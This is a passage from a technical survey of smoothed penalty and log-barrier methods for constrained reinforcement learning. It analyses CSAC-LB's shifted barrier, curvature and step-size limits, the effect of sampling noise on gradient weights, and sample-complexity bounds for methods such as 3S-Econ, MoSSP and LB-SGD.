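*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear extension in an algorithm called CSAC-LB. The algorithm builds on Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method that stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it. One kind of critic network learns to predict an action's future reward, another learns to predict its future cost, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost.

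The researchers were concerned that the extension still has a gradient when the constraint holds, which can cost return. They removed it by changing the input. With their barrier factor μ renamed t, and with x as the predicted cost and d as the limit, their penalty is

ψ̃_t(max(0, x − d) − 1), with t > 1.

Let g = x − d. When g is zero or negative, the barrier's input is −1 and the penalty is −(1/t)·log 1 = 0, so the penalty is flat on the safe side, as intended. When g is positive, the penalty is −(1/t)·log(1 − g) up to g = 1 − 1/t², and a line of slope t after that.

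This change brings back the kink that the smoothing was meant to avoid. The slope is 0 just inside the limit and 1/t just outside it. By the subdifferential condition, the penalty is exact in a convex problem only if λ* is at most 1/t. Since t exceeds 1, the penalty cannot be exact for any such problem with λ* of 1 or more. Baohe Zhang and colleagues set t = 2 in their experiments, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

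When λ* lies between 1/t and t, the violation in a convex problem is at most 1 − 1/(tλ*). In the running example, the optimality equation is 1/(t(1 − u)) = 1 − u, so u = 1 − 1/√t. Raising t would sharpen an ordinary barrier, but here it increases the violation from 0.29 at t = 2 to 0.68 at t = 10 and 0.90 at t = 100. This happens because the barrier is shifted by 1, so as t grows, the penalty approaches an infinite wall at g = 1, one unit of cost beyond the limit.

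If λ* is above t, the penalty does not keep the policy within the limit. With t = 2, for example, the delivery robot settles at speed 2, where its cost is twice the limit. How serious a one-unit violation is depends on the task, since one unit is 4% of a limit of 25 but ten times the limit of 0.1 in Point Gather.

Replacing the 1 with a smaller shift s, between 1/t² and 1, would help because it raises the outer slope to 1/(ts). At s = 1/t² the slope is t and the logarithmic part disappears, which leaves a plain hinge of weight t. Multiplying the original penalty by a weight κ would also work, since the threshold then becomes κ ≥ tλ*.

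Baohe Zhang and colleagues state a proposition that the maximum gap between the constrained optimum and the value from their penalised problem "is bounded by 0". They omit the proof for lack of space and cite a similar derivation in earlier work on barriers for PPO. If the proposition means that the two values are equal, the running example contradicts it. With t = 2, the objective is 0.25 and the penalised objective is 0.42, while the constrained optimum is 0.5.

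The proposition is true on one reading. The penalty is zero for every feasible policy, so the penalised minimum can't be higher than the constrained one, and neither can f at the penalised minimum. The gap is therefore at most zero, and it can be negative because the policy may achieve a better objective by breaking the limit. This inequality guarantees little, since a quadratic penalty also satisfies it.

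The abstract of the journal version, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not mention a performance bound. It describes a pessimistic cost estimate, the larger of two cost critics' predictions. If this estimate is too high by e at the optimum, the true violation is smaller than the estimated violation by e. This can offset part or all of the violation, but the outer slope of the penalty is still 1/t if its formula is unchanged.

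All these figures are for a penalty computed from the policy's expected cost. CSAC-LB instead computes the penalty from the predicted cost of the action chosen at each state sampled from the buffer, and then averages the penalties. This can be stricter or looser than the CMDP constraint. Suppose the limit is 25, and the predicted cost is 10 in half of the sampled states and 30 in the other half. The average cost is 20, which is within the limit, but the penalty still acts on every state in the second half. Near a hazard, the predicted cost may exceed 25 whatever the policy does, in which case the penalty always applies there.

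Averaging also smooths the kink. When predicted costs vary across states, a small change in the policy moves the predicted cost across the limit in only a few states, so the average slope changes gradually. The threshold λ* ≤ 1/t then no longer determines whether expected cost ends above or below d, which may partly explain why CSAC-LB satisfied its constraints in simulated locomotion with t as low as 2. Another complication is that the buffer holds states that older policies visited, and the current policy may visit them at quite different rates.

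## Curvature and sampling noise at equal violation

Narrowing the bend moves the optimum closer to the limit for any of these smoothings, but it also makes the gradient less stable. Two quantities measure this loss of stability: the largest step size at which gradient descent still converges, and the noise in the weight on the cost gradient when the constraint value is only an estimate. For a fair comparison, both are calculated for each penalty at the same distance ε between the optimum and the limit. The results below are original calculations unless a source is named.

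### How curvature limits the step

Near a minimum with second derivative H, gradient descent with step size s multiplies the remaining error by 1 − sH at every step. The error shrinks only if s is below 2/H. With many parameters, H is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For the penalised objective f(θ) + κφ(g(θ)), the Hessian is

∇²f + κφ′(g)·∇²g + κφ″(g)·∇g∇gᵀ.

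At the optimum, κφ′(g) equals λ(u), which is close to λ* for every smoothing, so the first two terms hardly depend on the choice of penalty. The third term grows as the bend narrows. It adds κφ″(g)·‖∇g‖² to the curvature, but only along ∇g. This single stiff direction can therefore force small steps in every direction.

Li and colleagues write out this Hessian for the softplus and bound its effect. Before weighting by κ, the gradient of each softplus term changes at a rate of at most L_a + C₁/4 + C₀/(4δ), where L_a bounds how fast ∇g changes and C₀ and C₁ are their growth constants for ‖∇g‖². Only C₀/(4δ) depends on the width. In the running example, g is linear with slope 1, so the bound reduces to 1/(4δ), which the softplus reaches at the constraint limit.

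Because the penalty's curvature scales with ‖∇g‖², the same penalty can allow large steps in one region of parameter space and only small ones in another. If a small parameter change moves the expected cost ten times as far, the stable step is up to a hundred times smaller. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to address this problem. While the policy violates the limit, CSPO adds a quadratic penalty (α/2)·w·g², where w is roughly 1/‖∇g‖² and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The curvature this adds along ∇g is αw‖∇g‖², or about α, however steep the constraint is.

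Scaling the penalty down where the constraint is steep also weakens its correction of violations there. In the Humanoid task, CSPO took 2.3 epochs on average to return to safety from the flattest 30% of violating states and 6.2 epochs from the steepest 30%. On its own, such a penalty would leave a violation of about λ*‖∇g‖²/α, but CSPO combines it with a learned multiplier.

### The same distance from the limit

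On the curved part of the smoothed hinge, the weight on the cost gradient is κg/μ and the penalty curvature is κ/μ. An optimum at g = ε has weight λ(ε), so the curvature is λ(ε)/ε. For the log barrier, the weight is 1/(t·|g|) and the curvature is 1/(t·g²). An optimum at g = −ε has weight λ(−ε), so the curvature is λ(−ε)/ε. In both cases the curvature is the weight divided by the distance from the limit, or about λ*/ε when ε is small. The barrier's optimum therefore stays inside the limit with almost no more curvature than the hinge's.

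The two penalties differ in curvature away from the optimum. The smoothed hinge's curvature is constant along its curved part, while the barrier's quadruples each time the distance to the limit halves.

The softplus penalty has curvature λ(1 − λ/κ)/δ at its optimum and a maximum curvature of κ/(4δ) at the limit. Setting κ = 2λ* puts the optimum on the limit for any width δ. The curvature there is then λ*/(2δ), which can be made arbitrarily small by increasing δ, but this choice of κ requires knowing λ*.

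An approximate value of λ* still helps. Setting κ to twice an estimate that is off by a fraction r makes the optimum miss the limit by about 2rδ. Choosing δ so that this distance is ε gives a curvature of about rλ*/ε. An estimate within 10% of λ* therefore cuts the curvature to about a tenth of the smoothed hinge's.

The table applies these formulas to the running example, minimising ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The parameters put each optimum 0.1 from x = 1, except in the softplus row with κ = 2. The objective has a curvature of 1, so the step limit is 2/(1 + c), where c is the penalty curvature at the optimum.

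| Penalty | Position x | Side | Curvature at optimum | Largest curvature | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed hinge, κ = 1.5, μ = 0.167 | 1.1 | over | 9 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Log barrier, t = 9.09 | 0.9 | under | 11 | unbounded | 0.17 |
| Softplus, κ = 1.5, δ = 0.247 | 1.1 | over | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Softplus, κ = 2, δ = 0.1 | 1.0 | on the limit | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Softplus, κ = 3, δ = 0.183 | 0.9 | under | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
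| Softplus, κ = 20, δ = 0.035 | 0.9 | under | 30 | 142 | 0.065 |

The softplus is by far the gentlest penalty when κ is within a factor of about two of 2λ*, and the harshest when κ is far too high. When the optimum is on the safe side of the limit, the softplus has higher curvature there than the barrier once κ exceeds about 4.6λ*. Guessing κ high and making δ small, as advised earlier, keeps the optimum close to the limit but reduces the largest stable step.

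The smoothed hinge avoids this problem because its curvature depends only on κ/μ. For example, κ = 20 with μ = 2.2 gives the same row of the table as κ = 1.5 with μ = 0.167.

The step limits hold only near each optimum. The barrier in the table has a curvature of 44 at x = 0.95, where a step of 0.17 is already about four times too large. Kervadec and colleagues' linear extension stops the curvature from rising further, but only after it has reached t³, about 750 here.

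Usmanova and colleagues handle this in LB-SGD by choosing a new step size at every iteration. No step may cover more than half of the remaining distance to the limit, which bounds how much the curvature can grow during the step. For a linear constraint, their bound on the curvature is the curvature of f plus 8/(t·a²) times the squared slope of g along the step, where a = −g is the distance to the limit. Near the barrier's optimum in the table, this bound is 89, so LB-SGD's step is at most 1/89, or 0.011. That is about 15 times smaller than the step that would be stable there, but the smaller step is guaranteed to stay feasible.

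### How small the curvature can be

No penalty that starts flat at the limit can do better than the smoothed hinge. Suppose the weighted penalty has zero boundary slope and its curvature never exceeds L. At a constraint value u > 0, its slope is then at most Lu. The optimality condition requires this slope to equal λ(u), so

u ≥ λ(u)/L.

The smoothed hinge meets the bound with equality on its curved part, where L = κ/μ. In the running example λ(u) = 1 − u, so the violation is at least 1/(L + 1). Keeping the violation below 0.01 requires a curvature of at least 99 and a step limit of 0.02, whatever the shape of the penalty.

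If the boundary slope is b instead of zero, the same argument gives

|u| ≥ |λ(u) − b|/L.

So the distance from the limit depends on how far the boundary slope is from the multiplier, which explains the softplus row with κ = 1.5. Its boundary slope is 0.75 and the multiplier at its optimum is 0.9, so its slope has to rise by only 0.15, while the slope of the smoothed hinge has to rise by the full 0.9.

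Without an estimate of λ*, no choice of b is safe. Suppose that λ* could be anywhere between 0 and κ, that the trade-off curve is straight near the limit, and that the optimum must be within ε of the limit for every such λ*. The penalty's slope must then rise from 0 to κ over a width of at most 2ε, so its curvature must reach κ/(2ε) somewhere.

One function that achieves this is the convex function closest to max(0, x) among those whose curvature never exceeds β. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) proved in *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones* that there is exactly one such function. Its slope rises linearly from 0 at x = −1/(2β) to 1 at x = 1/(2β), and its value is never more than 1/(16β) from the hinge. At the same maximum curvature, the largest gap is 1/(2β) for the Moreau envelope and about 0.17/β for the softplus.

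These gaps are errors in the penalty's value and do not translate into violations. Part of the improvement comes from subtracting a constant, which does not affect training. Apart from that constant, the optimal function is the smoothed hinge shifted half a width towards the safe side. Its slope at the boundary is half its weight, so, like the softplus, it puts the optimum on the limit at κ = 2λ* and below it for larger κ.

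### Noise in the gradient weight

Let ĝ = g + e be the batch estimate of the constraint value, where e has mean zero and standard deviation σ. (This σ is a number and has nothing to do with the sigmoid function σ(·).) The weight on the cost gradient is then κφ′(ĝ). To first order,

κφ′(ĝ) ≈ κφ′(g) + κφ″(g)·e,

so the standard deviation of the weight is the penalty curvature times σ. The curvature that limits the step also amplifies the noise.

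At the optimum, the smoothed hinge and the barrier both have a weight of about λ* and a curvature of about λ*/ε, so the relative noise in the weight is σ/ε for both. For the softplus with κ = 2λ*, it is σ/(2δ). The estimates of ∇f and ∇g are also noisy, but their noise is about the same for all the penalties because the weight that multiplies ∇g is close to λ* at every optimum.

Usmanova and colleagues' error bound for the barrier's gradient includes the same term, Lσ/(t·a·â), where L is the largest value of ‖∇g‖, a is the true distance to the limit and â is the estimated distance. When a and â are close, this term is the barrier's curvature times σ times the size of the cost gradient.

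Averaging over n trajectories divides σ by √n, so halving ε at constant relative noise takes four times as many trajectories. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* gives a steeper rule for the barrier, in which the number of samples grows as the distance to the power −4. This rule applies when t is fixed. The error in the weight is then about σ/(t·a²·√n), so a policy that drifts to half the distance needs 16 times the data for the same absolute accuracy. Raising t to move the optimum closer shrinks 1/t in proportion to ε, which changes the power to −2.

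A smaller step averages out some of the noise. Suppose the penalty supplies most of the curvature along ∇g and the step size is h divided by that curvature, with h below 2. If noise in the weight is the main source of error, the policy's true constraint value fluctuates around the optimum with a standard deviation of σ·√(h/(2 − h)). This equals σ at h = 1, because each step cancels the last estimate, including its error, and falls to 0.23σ at h = 0.1. A sharper penalty has more curvature, so it needs a smaller step size to keep h, and therefore the fluctuation, the same.

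### Smoothing narrower than the noise

The ratio σ/ε can't keep growing for the hinge-based penalties, because their weight lies between 0 and κ. A random weight in that range with mean λ* has a standard deviation of at most √(λ*(κ − λ*)). The unsmoothed hinge reaches this maximum because its weight is either 0 or κ. Once the smoothing width is well below σ, most estimates fall outside the smoothed region, and the smoothed hinge behaves almost like the unsmoothed one.

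The noise also moves the optimum. If steps are small and the errors in ĝ are independent of the errors in the gradients, training follows the average weight. For a hinge with normally distributed errors, the average weight is κ·N(g/σ), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises smoothly from 0 to κ and equals κ/2 at the limit, much like the softplus slope. Samakhoana and Grimmer mention convolution with a Gaussian as a classic way to smooth a function, and a noisy cost estimate smooths a hinge in this way even when no smoothing is intended.

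The hinge is therefore no longer exact when training is noisy. It settles where κ·N(g/σ) = λ*, which is on the limit only if κ = 2λ*. At κ = 20λ* it settles about 1.6σ below the limit. A large κ thus gives a safer policy than the exactness theorem suggests, but also a lower return.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 25, λ* = 0.5, κ = 2 and the trade-off curve is straight. If the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 10 and each batch holds 100 runs, σ is 1.

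A smoothed hinge with μ = 8 puts the optimum at an expected cost of 27. The curvature is 0.25, so the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.25, half its mean. This noise hardly moves the optimum.

With μ = 0.4 and no noise, the optimum would be at 25.1, above the limit. The first-order formula gives the weight a standard deviation of 5, which is impossible for a number between 0 and 2. The weight is actually 0 or 2 in about 87% of batches, and training settles at a cost of about 24.5, below the limit. A plain hinge settles at about 24.3. Narrowing the bend from 8 to 0.4 removes most of the benefit of smoothing, and the policy's final cost then depends more on the batch size than on μ.

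Both problems shrink with larger batches. With 10,000 runs per batch, σ is 0.1 and the bend of 0.4 works roughly as designed, although the noise in the weight is still about as large as the weight itself. Averaging the cost estimate over several recent batches has a similar effect without extra data, but the weight then lags behind the policy, as a learned multiplier does.

### Why the barrier's weight has no mean

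For the barrier, the relative noise of σ/ε is only a first-order figure, and the exact calculation is worse. The weight computed from a batch is 1/(t·|ĝ|). Under normally distributed errors, ĝ has a positive probability density around zero. Let c be a lower bound on this density between −r and 0. For any ρ between 0 and r, the estimates between −r and −ρ contribute at least

(c/t)·log(r/ρ)

to the mean of the weight. This grows without bound as ρ tends to zero, so the mean is infinite. Discarding batches with a positive ĝ does not help, because the argument uses only negative ones.

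Averaging the weights from many batches is unreliable because a few batches with cost estimates very near the limit dominate the average. Averaging the cost estimates before dividing is better because it makes estimates that close to the limit rarer, but with normal errors the mean weight is still infinite at every batch size. Usmanova and colleagues describe the estimator as biased and possibly heavy-tailed, and call their algorithm "very sensitive" to this noise.

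In the example with a limit of 25, a barrier with t = 1 puts the optimum at a cost of 23. With σ = 1, the estimate exceeds the limit in 2.3% of batches, which leaves the logarithm undefined. In another 0.6% of batches, the weight is above 10, more than 20 times its correct value of 0.5. That is about six updates in a training run of 1,000. With an ordinary step size, any one of them could push the policy far inside the limit or otherwise damage it.

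To guard against estimation error, LB-SGD sets the step size using a lower confidence bound on the distance instead of the estimate itself. For a failure probability of 1% per estimate, the bound is at least 2.1σ below the estimate. At a cost of 23, the estimated distance is 2 and σ is 1, so the bound is negative and the algorithm has no safe step. With four times as many runs, σ falls to 0.5 and about half of the distance remains.

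An easier remedy is to cap the weight. The linear extension caps it at t, so both the mean and the variance are finite. In the example, the cap is 1 and the average weight at a cost of 23 is 0.57 instead of 0.5, so the policy settles slightly further inside the constraint.

The cap has to apply to the penalty's slope. Baohe Zhang and colleagues warn that clipping the barrier's value makes it flat beyond the clipping point, so a policy over the limit gets no gradient to move it back towards safety.

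Belouadah and colleagues apply two of these precautions to CSPO's scaling factor w, clipping it and smoothing it with a moving average over iterations. The precautions are needed because w, like the barrier's weight, is the reciprocal of an estimate. When the true cost gradient is small, much of the estimated ‖∇g‖² is sampling noise, which tends to make w too small and the correction too weak. They list noisy cost gradients as a limitation of the method, especially when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

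## Training steps and samples needed for a small violation

Reducing the violation to ε generally takes a smoothing width of order ε, which makes the penalty's curvature of order 1/ε. The gradient of the smoothed objective then changes at a rate of at most L, where L is also of order 1/ε. By standard results, if the objective is convex, gradient descent comes within ε of its minimum in about L/ε steps, or order 1/ε². Accelerated methods, which add momentum, need about √(L/ε) steps, or order 1/ε. If the objective is not convex, gradient descent needs about L/ε² steps, or order 1/ε³, to make the gradient smaller than ε. Estimating the safety cost from samples adds further factors to these counts.

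### Convex problems with exact gradients

For the softplus, Li and colleagues choose the width from their violation bound for training that stops early. With m constraints and κ ≥ 2λ_max, they set

δ = ε/(4m·log 2).

The total violation is then at most ε, and f is at most κε/2 above the constrained optimum, once the smoothed objective is within κε/4 of its minimum. The smoothing width is 0.36ε with one constraint and about ε/277 with a hundred.

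Their Corollary 1 puts the number of accelerated steps at order ε^(−3/2), which is higher than necessary. The standard rate is √(L/ε), but the printed bound has L/√ε, with no root over L. Here L grows as κm²C₀/ε, so taking the root gives a count of order

m·√C₀·R/ε,

where R is the distance from the starting point to the solution. The weight κ cancels because the accuracy required of the smoothed objective, κε/4, also grows with κ. The printed bound still holds for small ε, but it is too large by a factor that grows as 1/√ε.

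In the running example, with κ = 2 and a start at x = 0, the textbook bound for ε = 0.01 is about 14,000 steps of plain gradient descent or 240 accelerated steps. For ε = 0.001, the bounds are about 1.4 million and 2,400 steps. Plain gradient descent on the smoothed penalty needs about 1/ε² steps in the worst case, as does subgradient descent on the unsmoothed hinge. So in convex problems, smoothing improves how the step count scales with ε only when the method is accelerated.

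Strong convexity reduces the number of steps further, and Li and colleagues prove a count of order 1/√ε, up to logarithms. In this case the count does depend on the square root of L. For the running example, which is strongly convex, the square root of L divided by the curvature of f is about 12 at ε = 0.01 and 37 at ε = 0.001. The number of steps is this figure times a logarithmic factor.

When there are many constraints, computing even one full gradient takes many evaluations. Li and colleagues therefore also analyse a method that evaluates one randomly chosen constraint, or one term of the objective, at a time. With ℓ terms in the objective and m constraints, it needs roughly √(ℓ + m) times fewer evaluations. But it requires the exact value of the chosen constraint, and an expected cost can only be estimated from sampled runs. The sigmoid of a noisy estimate does not average to the sigmoid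 of the true value, so averaging many small batches does not remove the error.

### Nonconvex problems with sampled costs

Liu and Xu prove a sample count for the smoothed hinge when the objective and constraints are both expectations. Their algorithm, 3S-Econ, uses an estimate ĝ of the constraint value, and an error in ĝ can change the weight on the cost gradient by up to κ/μ times that error. With μ of order ε, ĝ must be accurate to order ε² to keep the error in the weight below ε, which takes about ε⁻⁴ samples. The algorithm runs for about ε⁻⁴ steps, so drawing a new batch of this size at every step would take about ε⁻⁸ samples in total.

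SPIDER, a technique for tracking a slowly changing quantity, reduces the total number of samples. At most steps the algorithm estimates only the change in the constraint value since the previous step, by evaluating one small batch of about ε⁻² samples at both the old and the new parameters. The step size is of order ε², so the two evaluations nearly agree and their difference has little noise. Errors still build up, so the algorithm draws a fresh batch of about ε⁻⁴ samples every ε⁻² steps. The average is still about ε⁻² samples per step, which over about ε⁻⁴ steps gives a total of about ε⁻⁶. Halving ε multiplies the steps by 16 and the constraint samples by 64.

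The proof also separates the effect of the smoothing width μ from that of the training accuracy. Training to a gradient of size τ takes about τ⁻⁵/μ constraint samples while μ is at least τ, so halving μ doubles the samples but doesn't change the order of the step count. Once μ is below τ, halving it doubles the steps and quadruples the samples.

A point is near-stationary if the gradient of the full Moreau envelope of the smoothed objective is small. The guarantee is an average over the run, so it applies to an iterate drawn at random. The step count of ε⁻⁴ is lower than expected from the 1/ε curvature because the proof relies on the weak convexity constant ρ, which does not depend on μ.

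Liu and Xu assume that:

- the parameters stay in a bounded convex set of diameter D
- f and the constraint functions are weakly convex with bounded subgradients
- the samples come from a fixed distribution and have bounded variance
- the mean squared change in a sampled constraint value is at most a constant times the squared change in the parameters.

They also need a condition that keeps near-stationary points from being far outside the limit. With one constraint, it says that for every infeasible θ with a violation of at most B_g, some allowed y satisfies

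g(y) + (ρ̄/2)·‖y − θ‖² ≤ −B,

where B > 0 and ρ̄ exceeds the weak convexity constant ρ_g of the constraint. So there must be a safe point whose margin grows with its distance r from θ. Weak convexity limits how fast g can fall between θ and y, and combining the two inequalities gives

‖∇g(θ)‖ ≥ B/r + (ρ̄ − ρ_g)·r/2 ≥ √(2B(ρ̄ − ρ_g)).

The cost gradient therefore has norm at least c at infeasible points. Let G be the maximum norm of ∇f. The smoothed hinge has its full slope wherever the violation exceeds μ, so if κ exceeds G/c, the penalty gradient is larger than the objective gradient there. Any stationary point then exceeds the limit by at most μ.

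In the earlier example, f = −θ² for θ between 0 and 2, with the limit at θ = 1. The best constants for the condition are B = 0.5 and ρ̄ = 0.25, which give c = 0.5. Since G = 4, the theorem requires κ above 8, but any κ above 4 removes every stationary point beyond μ because the cost gradient is always 1. Under the guarantee, training can still stop at θ = 0, which is safe and stationary, but the return there is 0 instead of 1.

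With sampled, nonconvex constraints, B_g must also exceed mρ_g·D². Even a simple policy can fail this requirement. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), for θ between −6 and 6. The action costs 1 and the limit is 0.1. Then ρ_g is 0.096 and D is 12, so B_g must be above 13.9. That is more than any possible violation, so the condition has to hold at every infeasible θ, including θ = 6. The nearest safe θ is 8.2 away, so the distance term is at least 3.2. Since g is never below −0.1, no y satisfies the inequality. According to Liu and Xu, the requirement on B_g is unnecessary if the constraint value is known exactly and training starts near the feasible set, but a policy's expected cost has to be estimated.

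Their experiments agree with the theory on the roles of κ and μ. One task, on an income data set with 48,842 records, minimises unfairness between men and women while keeping the classification loss within 0.1% of its lowest value. With exact gradients, κ = 1 left a relatively large violation, κ = 10 worked best, and much larger values of κ slowed convergence. When they varied μ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², the violation closely followed it.

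The sampled version of 3S-Econ reached its target in this task after 910 passes over the constraint data. A stochastic version of the switching subgradient method did not reach it within the 200,000 passes allowed. The running times were much closer, at 537 and 1,030 seconds respectively, which the researchers attribute mainly to MATLAB overhead. The algorithm could periodically compute the exact constraint value because the data set is finite, but this isn't possible for a policy's expected cost.

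### Two results with exact constraint values

The sample counts are much lower when only the objective is noisy. The MoSSP method of Luxuan Li and colleagues handles constraints of the form c(x) = 0 whose values and gradients are exact. It needs about ε⁻⁴ samples of the objective's gradient with ordinary momentum and about ε⁻³ with recursive momentum, which corrects the running average by evaluating each sample at both the old and the new parameters. The ε⁻³ rate matches the best possible for unconstrained problems under the same smoothness assumption.

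These rates are for reaching points where the mean squared violation is at most ε². Luxuan Li and colleagues also define a weaker target, which requires only the gradient of the squared violation to be small. A point can meet this target and still be far from feasible. For example, if c(x) = x³ − 3x + 3, training that guarantees only the weaker target could stop at x = 1, where this gradient is zero but c is 1, even though c(x) = 0 has a solution near x = −2.1.

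Alcantara, Inoue and Takeda (2026), in *Improved KKT Complexity for First-Order Bilevel Optimization under Weak Lower-Level Convexity*, use a smoothed hinge without sampling. In a bilevel problem, one optimisation contains another. One example from their experiments is choosing weights for training examples, half of them mislabelled, so that a model trained with those weights does well on separate data. They express the inner problem as a single inequality, which requires the inner solution to be stationary to within a small tolerance. Their method takes projected gradient steps on the objective plus a smoothed hinge, such as the softplus.

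The tolerance has to be positive because the shortfall is never negative, which is also why a cost limit of zero causes trouble. With a positive tolerance, Alcantara and colleagues assume that the constraint has no stationary point on or beyond its limit. This assumption has the same purpose as Liu and Xu's minimum gradient c, and it ensures that the penalty weight, which the method raises when violations persist, eventually stops growing.

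The smoothing width shrinks during training as k^(−r), where k is the step number and r is between 0 and 1. After K steps, the best recent iterate has a violation of order K^(−r) and a stationarity error of order K^(−(1−r)/2). A narrower width lowers the violation but requires smaller steps, so the stationarity error falls more slowly. Ignoring constants, a million steps with r = 1/2 give a violation of 0.001 and a stationarity error of 0.03, while r = 1/3 gives 0.01 for both. With r = 1/3, reducing both errors to ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ steps, which matches the L/ε² rate when L is of order 1/ε. Solving the inner problems adds a logarithmic factor.

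### Staying feasible with a barrier

With the log barrier, ε measures lost return instead of violation. For a convex problem with one constraint, setting t = 1/ε keeps that loss at or below ε and puts the barrier's optimum about ε/λ* inside the limit. The rough count below assumes smooth f and g and is based on the step-size rule from Usmanova and colleagues' LB-SGD.

Near the optimum, both t⁻¹ and |g| are of order ε, so the curvature bound behind this rule is of order 1/ε and the step size is of order ε. In the running example, the step size is 0.010 for t = 10 and 0.0012 for t = 100. While the gradient norm is larger than ε, each step lowers the barrier objective by at least about half the step size times ε². This decrease is of order ε³, so the number of steps is of order ε⁻³.

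This assumes that the policy does not get much closer to the limit than its optimum is. If ‖∇g‖ is at least c near the limit, the barrier's gradient outweighs the objective's once |g| is below c/(tG), and further steps move the policy away from the limit. This condition on ‖∇g‖ only has to hold for safe policies close to the limit, unlike the condition for 3S-Econ. The one-parameter policy above meets it, since its cost gradient at the limit is 0.09.

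Because each step covers at most half of the distance to the limit, the policy stays feasible unless one of LB-SGD's confidence bounds on that distance is wrong. To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 steps, each bound can have at most a 0.001% chance of being wrong. At that level, the bound lies at least 3.4 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 2.1 for a risk of 1% per step. Keeping the same safety margin takes 2.5 times as many runs per step. The number of extra runs per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

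Estimating the gradient weight accurately increases the number of runs even more. With n runs per step and a standard deviation of σ per run, the error in the weight is of order σ/(ε√n). Reducing this error to ε takes about ε⁻⁴ runs per step. The earlier figure of ε⁻² was for constant relative noise, whereas here the noise has to shrink with ε. The total is then about ε⁻⁷ runs, so halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 128.

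For smooth functions, the smoothed hinge with fresh batches also needs ε⁻³ steps and ε⁻⁴ runs per step. Keeping the policy feasible throughout training therefore doesn't increase the order of the total number of runs, but it does require a feasible starting policy.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* applies LB-SGD to policies, where extra structure can reduce the number of steps and runs needed. Suppose the gap between the barrier objective and its global minimum is never more than a constant times the size of the gradient. A policy with a gap of Δ then has a gradient of at least order Δ, and one step reduces the gap by order εΔ². The number of steps to reach a gap of ε falls to order ε⁻², and the number of runs to order ε⁻⁶. Training also ends near the global optimum, whereas without this condition a small gradient could mean a poor stationary point.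 But the constant can be very large if some policies are almost deterministic, since their gradients are tiny even when a different policy would be much better.

### Which assumptions a neural policy meets

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Steps | Samples | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (Li and colleagues) | ε⁻¹ | none | total violation at most ε, objective within κε/2 | convex, exact gradients, a strictly feasible point |
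| Softplus, strongly convex (Li and colleagues) | ε^(−1/2) | none | 2-norm of violations at most ε, objective within √m·κε | as above, and f curves upward everywhere |
| 3S-Econ (Liu and Xu) | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ of the constraint | on average within ε of a point that meets the first-order conditions to ε | weakly convex, fixed distribution, a safe point near every infeasible one |
| MoSSP (Luxuan Li and colleagues) | ε⁻⁴ or ε⁻³ | same, of the objective | first-order conditions to ε in mean square | exact equality constraints, bounded values and gradients |
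| Smoothed bilevel penalty (Alcantara and colleagues) | ε⁻³ | none | first-order conditions to ε | exact smooth functions, no stationary point of the constraint on or beyond the limit |
| Log barrier (calculation above) | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁷ of the constraint | gradient of the barrier objective at most ε, feasible throughout with high probability | smooth, a feasible start, cost gradient nonzero near the limit |

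The convex results can apply to a planner that optimises visit frequencies in a finite CMDP with known dynamics, but not to one that optimises the parameters of a neural policy.

Two of the other assumptions, smoothness and a feasible start, are reasonable for such a policy. The expected cost is usually a smooth function of the parameters if costs are bounded, the discount factor is below 1, and the network is smooth with parameters that stay bounded. A feasible start is available in tasks where the policy can avoid all harm by doing nothing.

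The sampling assumptions are harder to meet. SPIDER evaluates the same samples under two policies, but runs from the old policy must be reweighted to represent the new one. If each of 100 action probabilities in a run rises by 1%, the run's weight is multiplied by 2.7. A simulator could instead replay the same random numbers under both policies. But if each run's cost is 0 or 1, the mean squared difference between the two costs is the probability that they differ. This probability usually shrinks in proportion to the change in parameters, not its square, so the assumption in 3S-Econ fails.

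The methods can't be ranked by these exponents because the sample counts cover different things. MoSSP's ε⁻³ counts samples of the objective but not evaluations of the constraint, while the ε⁻⁶ for 3S-Econ comes mostly from estimating the constraint. The exponents are also upper bounds, so a larger one may reflect a weaker proof. Liu and Xu conjecture that penalty methods need at least ε⁻⁵ in total for the kind of problem they study. They derive this by substituting a smoothness constant of 1/ε into a known lower bound for unconstrained problems. That bound comes from worst-case functions, and a smoothed penalty may be easier to optimize because all its extra curvature lies along the constraint gradients.

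## Removing the remaining error: schedules, margins and multipliers

At a fixed smoothing width, better optimisation only brings the policy closer to a slightly wrong optimum. Reducing the width during training, tightening the constraint limit, or learning the multiplier λ* can remove this error. Reducing the width needs no estimate of λ*, but it eventually restores the high curvature that smoothing was meant to avoid. Tightening the limit keeps the curvature low but reduces return somewhat. Learning the multiplier can work at a fixed width, but learned multipliers tend to oscillate.

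### Narrowing the bend during training

For convex problems, Boţ and Hendrich shrink the width of the Moreau envelope in proportion to 1/k at step k. The gradient's rate of change then grows in proportion to k, so the step size also shrinks as 1/k. With momentum, the objective comes within order (log k)/k of its true minimum. Boţ and Böhm remove the logarithm by coordinating the width with the momentum. A fixed width chosen for a known number of steps gives the same 1/k rate, so the schedule's benefit is that it doesn't require choosing the accuracy in advance.

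Both results concern the hinge-penalised objective, but they also bound the violation. If that objective is within e of its minimum and κ exceeds λ*, the violation is at most e/(κ − λ*). The constraint has to be linear in the parameters, which is true for a planner that optimises visit frequencies but not for a neural policy.

The running example minimises ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. With the smoothed hinge at κ = 1.5 and μ = 0.3/k, the constraint violation at the smoothed optimum falls from 0.167 at step 1 to 0.002 at step 100, while the penalty curvature rises from 5 to 500.

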